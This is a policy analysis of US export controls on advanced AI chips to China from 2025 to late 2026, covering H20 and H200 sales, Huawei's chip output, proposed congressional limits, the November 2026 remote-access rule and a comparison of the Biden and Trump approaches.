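Lost American sales help Huawei only if it can make the chips to replace them, so its output is central to the dispute. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and he expected most or all to stay in China. In a July letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) compared that figure with the more than 14 million AI chips it expected American companies to deploy in 2025. The committee concluded that restricting the H20 was unlikely to shift much demand to Chinese suppliers.

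The figure of 14 million probably includes many cheaper chips from other companies, or else it is too high. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $156 billion a year worldwide, which would be only $11,000 for each of those chips, far less than its leading products cost. Even if the true number were a quarter as large, Huawei's estimated output would have been under 6% of it.

The official estimate of Huawei's output may have been too low, since IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because officials were estimating how many chips Huawei could make in China that year, while IDC counted deliveries, which could include older stock and chips made abroad. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that US officials were making policy with a poor idea of the size of their country's main competitor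 in AI chips.

Huang was right that China could make AI chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 of them in the first half of 2026, up to 90% more than a year earlier, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks also increased their shipments.

It's less clear how much of this growth American restrictions caused. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 between the two periods, while Huawei's rose by at most 272,000, so Huawei replaced no more than about half of what Nvidia lost. The rest went to other suppliers or went unfilled. Money was probably not Huawei's main constraint, since it had state funding and chipmaking tools were scarce. Huawei may have benefited less from the extra revenue than from having customers with no choice but to help it find and fix faults in its software.

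### When a sale takes business from Huawei

Critics of the decision to allow H20 sales to China objected that every chip sold gives a rival more computing power. Supporters replied that China would otherwise buy the same computing power from Huawei. Who is right depends on whether Huawei could supply that many additional chips.

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power and prefer American chips, and the United States sells them 50.

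| | Huawei can make 30 | Huawei can make 80 |
|---|---|---|
| China's total without American sales | 30 | 80 |
| China's total with American sales | 80 | 100 |
| Computing power added | 50 | 20 |
| Sales Huawei loses | 0 | 30 |

In the first case Huawei sells everything it can make with or without American competition, so American sales raise the US market share but add their full amount to China's computing power. In the second case they reduce Huawei's sales by more than a third and add much less computing power. The argument for selling to China therefore becomes stronger as Huawei's output grows.

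In 2025 China was close to the first case. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that demand for AI chips there still exceeded supply. The chips that Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026 had as much raw processing power as about 100,000 H200s, even if they were all H20s.

The table also assumes that Chinese customers are free to buy the chips they prefer. If Beijing makes them buy Huawei's chips first, then in the second case Huawei sells all 80 of its units and Nvidia sells only the remaining 20. China's total computing power stays the same, and Huawei loses no sales.

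Beijing has moved toward that arrangement. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that Beijing told large technology companies to halt their H20 orders after Lutnick's remark about addiction, which Chinese leaders found insulting. By the time Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese officials were encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) notes that Chinese companies needed approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington permitted.

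This is the strongest evidence against selling to China as a way to keep it dependent, because Washington made the offer and Beijing discouraged its companies from accepting. Supporters of the sales can reply that years of American restrictions had taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, and that Lutnick's choice of words made things worse. They can also point out that Chinese companies kept buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers, and that smugglers found plenty of customers. But Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency was well under way before the controls, so freer sales might have slowed it but probably would not have ended it.

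### A limit based on China's best chip

The House committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, agreed with Lutnick that sales could keep Chinese companies reliant on American hardware, but he thought Lutnick was using the wrong comparison. A limit set at "fourth best" rises as American chips improve, even if Chinese chips haven't.

Moolenaar proposed selling China only chips slightly better than the best one it could make in commercial quantities. He also wanted to keep China's total computing power, from imports and its own factories, below 10% of America's. Without the second limit, China could accumulate a great deal of it through what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

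The cap on the total is the more useful part because it addresses the objection that every sale adds computing power. It also requires accurate knowledge of Chinese production, and the conflicting figures for 2025 suggest officials did not have it.

Deciding which chip is slightly better is difficult. Moolenaar argued in July that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. But the H20 has about a fifth of the 910C's speed as measured by total processing performance (TPP). It may be better for answering users' questions and worse for training, so officials would need to decide which task they cared about before setting the limit.

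### Market share in models

Customers can mix the layers of the stack, although the fourth premise treats it as a unit. A bank in Brazil can run DeepSeek's free model on Nvidia's chips, which gives the United States a chip customer and China a user of its model. Huang was content with this, telling reporters in Washington that every civilian model "should run best on the U.S. technology stack", wherever the model came from.

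Moolenaar warned that large H20 sales could give Chinese companies the computing power to develop good models and release them for free. He considered such free releases a deliberate strategy to become the global standard. On this view, selling American chips to Chinese AI developers increases the market share of American hardware but helps reduce that of American models.

The White House evidently saw models as a separate contest, because in the Action Plan it wanted American developers to offer leading open models. But it gave little evidence for the claim that whoever has the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards. A country that buys American chips depends on the United States for new hardware and technical support, but it need not adopt American rules on surveillance or free speech, and it can keep running the chips it has if relations worsen. Market share probably brings revenue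 and some influence, but the military benefits the White House predicted are much harder to trace.

### Selling to third countries

Most of the objections to selling to China are weaker for sales to Brazil, India or the Gulf states. A chip that stays in an Indian data centre and serves Indian customers adds nothing to China's computing power, and the Indian government has no domestic equivalent of Huawei to protect. Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wanted to offer such countries ready-made systems before Huawei became the default choice, according to a summary of their conversation in Spoken Goods' *All-In with Chamath, Jason, Sacks & Friedberg*. Sacks thought the United States had already lost the market for 5G mobile networks in this way.

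The main objection is that Huawei had few chips to export, so American companies faced little competition. To match the roughly 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's project in Malaysia, for example, Huawei would need about 108,000 chips like the 910C. That is more than half of what American officials thought Huawei could make in 2025, and nearly a fifth of what it shipped in China in the first half of 2026. With Chinese customers still short of chips, each chip Huawei exported would leave an order at home unfilled.

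The danger of losing these markets to Huawei was therefore small in 2025. Supporters of the export programme reasonably answer that countries choose their suppliers years in advance and that Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year. Selling early does the United States little harm if the chips stay where the seller sends them and the buyer uses them as described.

The Malaysian project also shows why that condition matters. The chips count toward American market share in a third country, but a Chinese company uses them. A government that looked only at sales would count the project as a success, even though it gives a Chinese company access to more computing power.

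Sacks's own target, an 80% worldwide share for American companies, offers the simplest reason to treat chip sales to China differently from sales to other countries. Lutnick wanted more than half of the world's AI computing power to be in the United States. If half of it were there and ran on American chips, American companies would need to supply only 60% of the rest to reach 80% worldwide. If China had 15% of the world's computing power and used only Chinese chips, American companies could still supply the other 85%. The United States would then win by Sacks's measure without selling any chips to China.

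## December 2025 to October 2026: selling older chips and the return of the sliding scale

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200, which is far faster than the H20, and AMD's comparable MI325X. JD Supra reports that the government wanted a 25% fee in return, a sign that revenue had become an aim of chip policy. Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

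The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is the market-share argument. In the rule itself, BIS appealed to American technological superiority, explaining that the conditions should ensure China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Under this wording, a small US lead would be enough, whereas Sullivan had wanted the largest possible lead.

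### What each condition was for

| Condition for case-by-case review | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Keep China behind the best American chips |
| The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports neither delay American orders nor use factory capacity that American customers need | Supply American buyers first |
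| China gets at most half as much processing power, in any one chip, as American customers have received | Keep China behind in quantity |
| No military, intelligence or weapons users, including by remote access | Deny military uses |
| Cloud companies give model weights trained on the chips only to users named in the licence | Control who gets the models |
| An independent American laboratory tests a sample of every shipment | Confirm that the chips match the application |

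BIS set the performance limits just above the AMD chip's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

Capping exports to China at half of a chip's American sales closes an old loophole, because a chip designed only for China, like the H20, has no American sales and so could not qualify for case-by-case review. The cap does less to limit China's total. If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could receive one million, and there would be a separate allowance for the MI325X.

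The ban on military users covers direct sales and rented access, but the Chinese military mostly adopts models built by commercial companies. The condition on model weights comes closer to addressing that problem. Read literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on H200s, since anyone can download published weights. BIS would have trouble enforcing this, because an outsider usually can't tell which chips a developer used to train a model.

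Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so to qualify, the chips have to pass through American territory on their way to China, where a laboratory can test them and the US government can tax them before they leave. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips at the same time, using the same performance thresholds.

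### How far behind the H200 is

Nvidia reported in November 2026 that it had begun shipping Vera Rubin, its newest system. The figures below for the Rubin chip are from Nvidia's January 2026 announcement. They include a training speed of 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 140,000.

| Chip | TPP | Compared with H200 | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Compared with H200 |
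|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15× | 4.0 | 0.8× |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1× | 4.8 | 1× |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3× | 8.0 | 1.7× |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 8.8× | 22 | 4.6× |

Rubin does arithmetic about 58 times as fast as the H20 and about nine times as fast as the H200. The two older chips differ much less in memory bandwidth, where Rubin has 5.5 times as much as the H20 and 4.6 times as much as the H200. The H20 was already good at running finished models, so the H200 mainly gave China a better chip for training new ones, and training was what the Biden administration had tried hardest to obstruct.

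The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 of 2022. By that measure, a Chinese buyer in late 2026 was about four years behind the best American chip. That gap is close to the one officials had tried to keep in chipmaking equipment in the 1990s, which was two generations, or three to four years.

The January 2026 rule only partly resembles the old sliding scale. Officials in the 1990s kept raising the limit on computers, but the rule's limits are fixed, and it covers only chips that were already on sale when BIS published it. Unless BIS amends the rule, the chips China can buy will fall further behind the newest ones every year. Kessler said controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which suggests that he expected to amend the rule, but he gave no schedule.

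The justification for sales had also changed. Officials used to argue that China could get equivalent chips elsewhere. But in 2025 no foreign supplier sold an equivalent of the H200, and Huawei could not match its speed or supply as many chips as Chinese companies wanted. Refusing to sell would therefore have put China at a disadvantage, so the administration instead justified sales by the hope that Chinese developers would stay dependent on American chips.

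### A limit pegged to what China can make

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, also wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American chips, but he wanted to sell them only chips slightly better than China's own. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, he called this limit a "rolling technical threshold" and proposed setting it by four properties that BIS already measured: total processing performance, performance per unit of chip area, connection speed and memory bandwidth. American intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production every year. The same limit would apply to chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers.

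On April 15, 2026, Moolenaar introduced a stricter version as a bill, the US House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026). It has four main terms:

- An exported chip could have at most 110% of the performance of the best chip that China makes in volume.
- A Chinese chip would count only if its makers could meet at least 25% of the yearly demand from buyers in China and other restricted countries.
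- If no Chinese chip passed that test, officials would refuse every application.
- Officials would also presume refusal once those buyers' total computing power, including what they rent abroad, exceeded 5% of America's. Moolenaar's letter had proposed 10%.

How much the two kinds of limit differ depends on how fast China's own industry improves. Suppose the best American chip scores 100 today and 400 in four years. Washington could allow sales of chips that score up to one eighth as much as the best American chip, or up to 110% as much as the best Chinese chip. The first limit would rise from 12.5 to 50 over the four years, while the second would rise only as fast as the best Chinese chip improved.

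| Best Chinese chip in four years | Limit pegged to the American best | Limit pegged to the Chinese best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 11 |
| 40 | 50 | 44 |
| 80 | 50 | 88 |

If Chinese chipmaking stalls at 10, a limit pegged to the best American chip lets China buy chips five times better than its own, so China benefits from American progress even when it makes none itself. If China reaches 80, the same limit leaves American companies offering chips that few Chinese buyers want. A limit pegged to Chinese production avoids both results. It suits officials who want to take customers from Huawei while adding little to China's capabilities, but those who mainly want to preserve a margin over China would be better served by the limit pegged to American chips.

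To peg the limit to Chinese production, officials would need better figures on Chinese output than they had in 2025. China could also influence the limit by concealing or exaggerating its output. An advantage of 10% may be too small to win over a customer whose government wants it to buy Chinese chips, although Nvidia's software would add to the appeal.

The bill's test for volume production would probably have ruled out all sales in 2026. Huawei's models together made up about 28% of the units sold in China in the first half of the year. A single model would have needed nearly nine tenths of Huawei's shipments to reach 25% of sales, and an even larger share to reach 25% of demand, which exceeded sales. The bill also counts only chips manufactured in China, and Moolenaar had written to the Commerce Department in December 2025 that factories in Taiwan and South Korea appeared to have made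 Huawei's flagship chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

Even if officials had counted Huawei's 910C, the limit would have been a TPP of about 13,200, too low to allow the H200. One of the bill's stated purposes is to use American hardware to crowd Chinese suppliers out of their home market, but it would have left that market to them until their output grew. PolicySoup's *SCALE Act* listed the bill as still in committee in August.

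### The proposed ban on newer chips

Other members of Congress wanted to ban sales of newer chips outright. Ten days after Trump's announcement, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House (Congress.wiki, *AI OVERWATCH Act*). Senator Jim Banks got his own version into the Senate's annual defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to one greatly improves its chances of becoming law. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

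On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, agreed to attach the Act and two other export control bills to the final defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says the Act would bar sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, such as the B200, for at least 18 months. The H200 would stay under case-by-case review.

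The ban is less of a break with the sliding scale than it appears. If it took effect at the end of 2026 and lasted 18 months, it would expire in mid-2028, when the B200 would be about four years old. Congress could then extend the ban or let China buy a chip roughly as outdated as the H200 was in late 2026. Until then, the president could not offer Blackwell chips to Beijing in a trade negotiation.

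Some lawmakers thought Trump was already trading away security in this way. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Kessler in July that the president had made export controls a "bargaining chip". Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest pause in more than a decade. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the department had held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

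### Beijing rations the chips

China was slow to take up the offer. Before the January rule took effect, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended selling the H20, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By mid-May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, and had approved Lenovo and Foxconn as distributors. Asia Times reports that Nvidia had still delivered nothing, because Beijing was urging companies to put domestic chips first.

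Trump visited Beijing that month and added Nvidia's Jensen Huang to his delegation at the last minute. Semafor's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* describes hopes that Huang's presence would help break the impasse, but it did not. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. Trump said the H200 had come up, but that the Chinese "chose not to" buy it because "they want to try to develop their own". World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* reports both accounts, which are compatible if Trump raised H200 sales but not the export controls. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that the leaders signed nothing on AI and that deliveries remained stalled.

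The US government kept approving buyers, including a unit of ZTE, the telecoms company that the first Trump administration had penalised. On July 14 Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

The first sizeable deliveries came in the following weeks. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the US had allowed each to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. By then Beijing was running its own case-by-case system for imports (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so an H200 needed a licence from both governments.

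The two governments also wanted the chips in different places. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of them outside the mainland, to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales at home. BIS's default was still to refuse H200s to Chinese companies outside China. Hong Kong suited both governments, because US export rules treat it as part of China while China's customs system treats it as separate from the mainland. But Hong Kong cannot power all the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The 180,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had permission to buy but had not received would draw 126 megawatts at 700 watts each, excluding cooling.

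Sales then picked up. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, before it stopped shipping them. That would buy about 35,000 H200s even at $69,000 each, the approximate cost per chip of ByteDance's Malaysian project, which used newer chips and included other equipment. Nvidia must therefore have delivered well over the 20,000 known in August. The sales were still only 2% of its worldwide revenue that quarter, while China had provided 12.5% in early 2025.

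Washington had licensed much larger amounts, and the trade was small mostly because of Beijing. If all ten companies cleared by May had permission to buy 100,000 H200s each, they could have bought one million chips, with more than twice the processing power of everything Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026 (assuming Huawei shipped only 910Cs).

### Would China stay dependent if it could buy?

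The administration had expected Chinese developers to keep building on American technology if it offered them good enough chips. The developers largely behaved as expected, and the biggest companies obtained American approval and took the chips when they could get them. Contrary to the administration's expectations, the Chinese government let in only enough chips to relieve a shortage and held back the rest to help its own industry. Huang had warned that American restrictions would protect Huawei from competition, but in 2026 Beijing was providing much of that protection itself.

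Supporters of the sales can reasonably argue that China never received a dependable offer. Washington had already reversed itself on the H20 in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 Congress was preparing new bans. A government that expects another cutoff will limit its purchases however good the chips are. A steady policy over many years might have won more customers, and nothing in 2026 rules that out. But American export policy changes with presidents and crises, so a strategy that needs Beijing to trust Washington for a decade was bound to be hard to carry out.

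Beijing may also have been holding out for something better. Trump evidently thought a deal was possible, telling reporters after the summit that "something could happen". Chinese companies also had other sources of chips. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler about a possible loophole that may have allowed their foreign subsidiaries to obtain Blackwell chips. ByteDance's Malaysian project alone, with 36,000 B200s, had about four times the processing power of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. A company with that much computing power abroad had less reason to press its government for older chips at home.

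These explanations differ over what Beijing would have done with a better or steadier offer. In all of them, it did not want American companies to supply most of the market, and its order to keep chips off the mainland is hard to explain otherwise. If China admits American chips only where its own fall short, its purchases will shrink as its factories improve. How long it needs American chips would then depend more on how well the controls on chipmaking equipment hold than on which chips Washington agrees to sell.

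## November 2026: closing remote access, and what carried over from Biden to Trump

While Washington and Beijing were both rationing the H200, Chinese companies could still rent newer chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such rentals a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the hardware. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect its first licence requirement specifically for these rentals. The requirement is an interim final rule, which companies must obey immediately while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027.

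### What the rule requires

Selling computing power over a network has not counted as an export for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill to change that, but the Senate must also approve it. The existing rule probably explains why BIS attached its control to the chips and not to the rental service.

A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo in the same way. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that work as a unit.

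A change of use can also trigger the licence requirement, as Morrison Foerster notes. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese customer, even if it had no part in the original export.

Data centres that were already above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, so it is threatening to restrict the operator's future purchases instead. This should work well on a cloud company that plans to grow, but badly on one content to run its existing chips until they wear out.

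BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. But the American company still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

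The new rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to train a model in Malaysia, but it also formally removes most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The removed parts include the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, which was meant to keep Chinese companies from getting copies of American models. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that develop, make or store chips.

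### How much computing power the limit allows

| Chip | Number that reaches 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 760 |
| B200 | about 330 |
| Rubin | about 86 |

ByteDance's Malaysian project, with 36,000 B200s, has about 108 times the computing power the new limit allows. Biden's officials had set a higher limit. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception for "low amounts of compute" that would have let each buyer outside the embargoed countries import 26,900,000 TPP a year, more than twice the new limit.

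A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its theoretical peak would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS once proposed to control model weights. In three months it could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which would be useful but far from the frontier.

The limit is much looser for running finished models than for training them. H200s rented up to the limit could hold more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model. The limit also does little about small military users. The army laboratory that wanted 16 H100s in 2025 could have rented almost 50 times that many without reaching it. BIS has other rules for military buyers, but this one makes most sense as an attempt to keep Chinese companies from training leading models abroad.

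The obvious way to get around the rule would be to split the work among unlinked data centres. This could work for answering users' questions, because each copy of a model can run alone. But a large training run needs fast connections between its chips, and the rule counts linked data centres together. ByteDance would need more than a hundred separate sites to replace its Malaysian cluster, and it could not train one model efficiently across them.

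The limit is also fixed, so it will become stricter in effect as models need more computing power. A data centre could eventually need a licence to serve a Chinese bank or carmaker that only wants to run an ordinary model, because the recommender exemption covers online shops and social media but not business software in general.

### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already need a licence to receive the same chips. Its reasons are mostly the military ones given under Biden, but it also cites the less military dangers of "algorithmic theft" and "weaponized disinformation".

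The "super intelligence" chips in the rule are ordinary AI chips. Trump ordered the name change on September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had also agreed to the new term.

BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, while Chinese buyers of the B200 still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting B200s in a third country than of importing them. This difference suggests that BIS does not aim to treat remote access exactly like a shipment. Case-by-case review lets officials approve rentals that bring business to American companies, which fits the promise in the press release to spread American technology.

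John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, interpreted the rule more simply. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would help protect the country's lead in AI. His description is stricter than the case-by-case policy.

### The dispute inside the administration

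BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

Other accounts differ on who wrote the rule. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule, which could help the department answer its critics. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) says the State Department helped draft it. Several agencies may well have contributed, but it is odd that BIS disclaimed a rule it has to enforce.

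The dispute had become public three days earlier, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies wanted to put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on a trade blacklist and that Commerce, which was in charge, did not. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, NPR reported. Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it of passing some to China. The company said it complied with all applicable laws.

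*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, reports Trump's response to the dispute. He said that one side "wants to be friendly with China" and the other "wants to have a blowup with China", and that "they both are acceptable but they are different views."

Trump described the choice as one about relations with Beijing. He did not mention military danger, the American lead or market share, the reasons his officials had given for the controls. A president may reasonably keep two groups of advisers competing for his approval, but an official deciding on a licence then has no guidance on which of these reasons comes first, and the decision may depend on which agency has more influence that month.

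Kate Koren, a former Commerce official quoted in the same story, thought the scandal had weakened the case for selling to China, because Nvidia and Huang had been "key drivers" of that case. She thought policy was moving towards tighter controls, and expected the new rule to affect China far more than blacklisting one company would.

Deccan Chronicle reported in November that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, even though Washington still permitted the sales. For now, direct sales no longer support the policy of keeping Chinese developers on American chips, and BIS is also restricting the rentals that served some of the same customers.

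### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the rule took effect, for their third summit of the year. According to China, they agreed to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

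China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could retaliate by letting its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire as scheduled later that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions on divisions in Trump's administration. This gave them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump and negotiate with the friendlier agencies.

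Trump may have timed the rule to gain leverage at the summit, since he had threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier meetings with China. But the Megaspeed affair had also put Commerce under pressure to act that week, and nothing in the accounts of the summit suggests that Trump offered to withdraw the rule in return for anything.

The clearest link between export controls and trade talks involves another rule, which would extend restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule for a year. According to PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, BIS has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, which is also the deadline for extending the trade truce with China. The matching dates make it unlikely that officials set the timetable on security grounds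 alone.

### Biden and Trump on the four questions

The table gives each administration's answers, drawn from its officials and rules, to the four questions any doctrine must settle. Trump's answers are as of late 2026.

| Question | Biden | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The largest possible lead, fewer Chinese military uses, and frontier AI in American and allied hands | American market share, continued superiority and fewer military uses, with revenue and trade concessions as further aims |
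| Target | Every buyer in China, and the total computing power of most other countries | Buyers of newer chips in China, large Chinese users abroad, and five countries with a high risk of diversion |
| Mechanism | Scarce chips slow Chinese AI, and scarce tools slow China's substitutes | Scarce new chips slow Chinese AI, while sales of older ones keep its developers dependent |
| Relaxation | No stated condition | Case-by-case sales of older chips, and suspensions linked in practice to trade talks |

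The two administrations differ most in how they think chip exports to China affect the United States. Biden's officials thought an American chip in China helped a rival, and the first rationale that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists for their policy is to "choke off China's access to the future of AI". Trump's officials think some American chips in China help the United States. The two beliefs can coexist only if officials can separate the chips that help a rival from those that help the United States, and the January 2026 rule drew that line at roughly the H200.

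Trump has told Beijing that restrictions may ease if trade negotiations go well, an offer Biden never made. This gives China a reason to cooperate on minerals and tariffs, but not to change the military conduct that BIS still cites as the danger.

### What stayed in the law and what changed around it

The legal structure has stayed largely the same under the new president. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence for China, the foreign direct product rule still covers chips made in Taiwan, and contract manufacturers must still presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country subject to licence requirements.

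Since November 2023, a Biden rule has required Chinese-owned companies outside China to have a licence to buy advanced chips. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31. The guidance clarified who could buy chips abroad but did not restrict renting access to them. Reuters reports that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies before the November 2026 rule.

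Licensing changed much more, most visibly in the approvals for the H200. The use of the Entity List changed too. In December 2024 BIS added 140 companies to it in a single update, while under Trump it stopped listing Chinese companies for a long period.

Yellen denied that the Biden administration sought a commercial advantage, whereas Trump's officials name sales as a measure of success. Officials' military language about the controls has hardly changed, perhaps because the law still requires a security reason, whatever else the government hopes to achieve.

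Biden relied on general categories for friendly countries. He excused Japan and the Netherlands from some requirements because they had adopted similar controls, and he planned limits on computing power for most of the world. Trump has dropped those limits, so countries such as Poland and Portugal no longer face a cap. He also deals with countries more individually. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the United Arab Emirates into a favoured group, which made more licence exceptions available for exports there. In November it singled out Singapore and four others as diversion risks, and threatened import restrictions or a lower export status for any country that tolerates evasion.

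Trump's approach avoids insulting many allies, but it gives each of them less certainty. A government could find its status in Biden's categories, whereas under Trump it has to watch how its neighbours' negotiations go.

### Steady tightening or no settled objective?

Morrison Foerster thinks "the long-term trend line is clear": BIS has kept expanding the controls since 2022, though unevenly. This describes Biden's years well, because every major update was stricter than the last, but Trump's main decisions are more mixed.

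| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Assurance of H20 licences | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the rule on affiliates | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| July 2026 | Better status for the United Arab Emirates | Looser |
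| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and five more countries | Tighter |

The November 2026 rule is the Trump administration's only decision in the table that tightened the controls and has lasted, though it is only weeks old. The administration also tightened them in April 2025 with its decision on the H20, but reversed that within three months. Counting decisions can be misleading, however, because the November rule may matter more than several of the others combined.

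The evidence for a steady trend is stronger in the range of activities that need a licence. BIS controlled shipments to China in 2022, sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad in 2023, memory in 2024 and large rentals in 2026. Even Trump, who wants to sell chips, has added to this list. This is probably because each gap became visible and embarrassing once companies used it, and because members of Congress from both parties kept asking about it.

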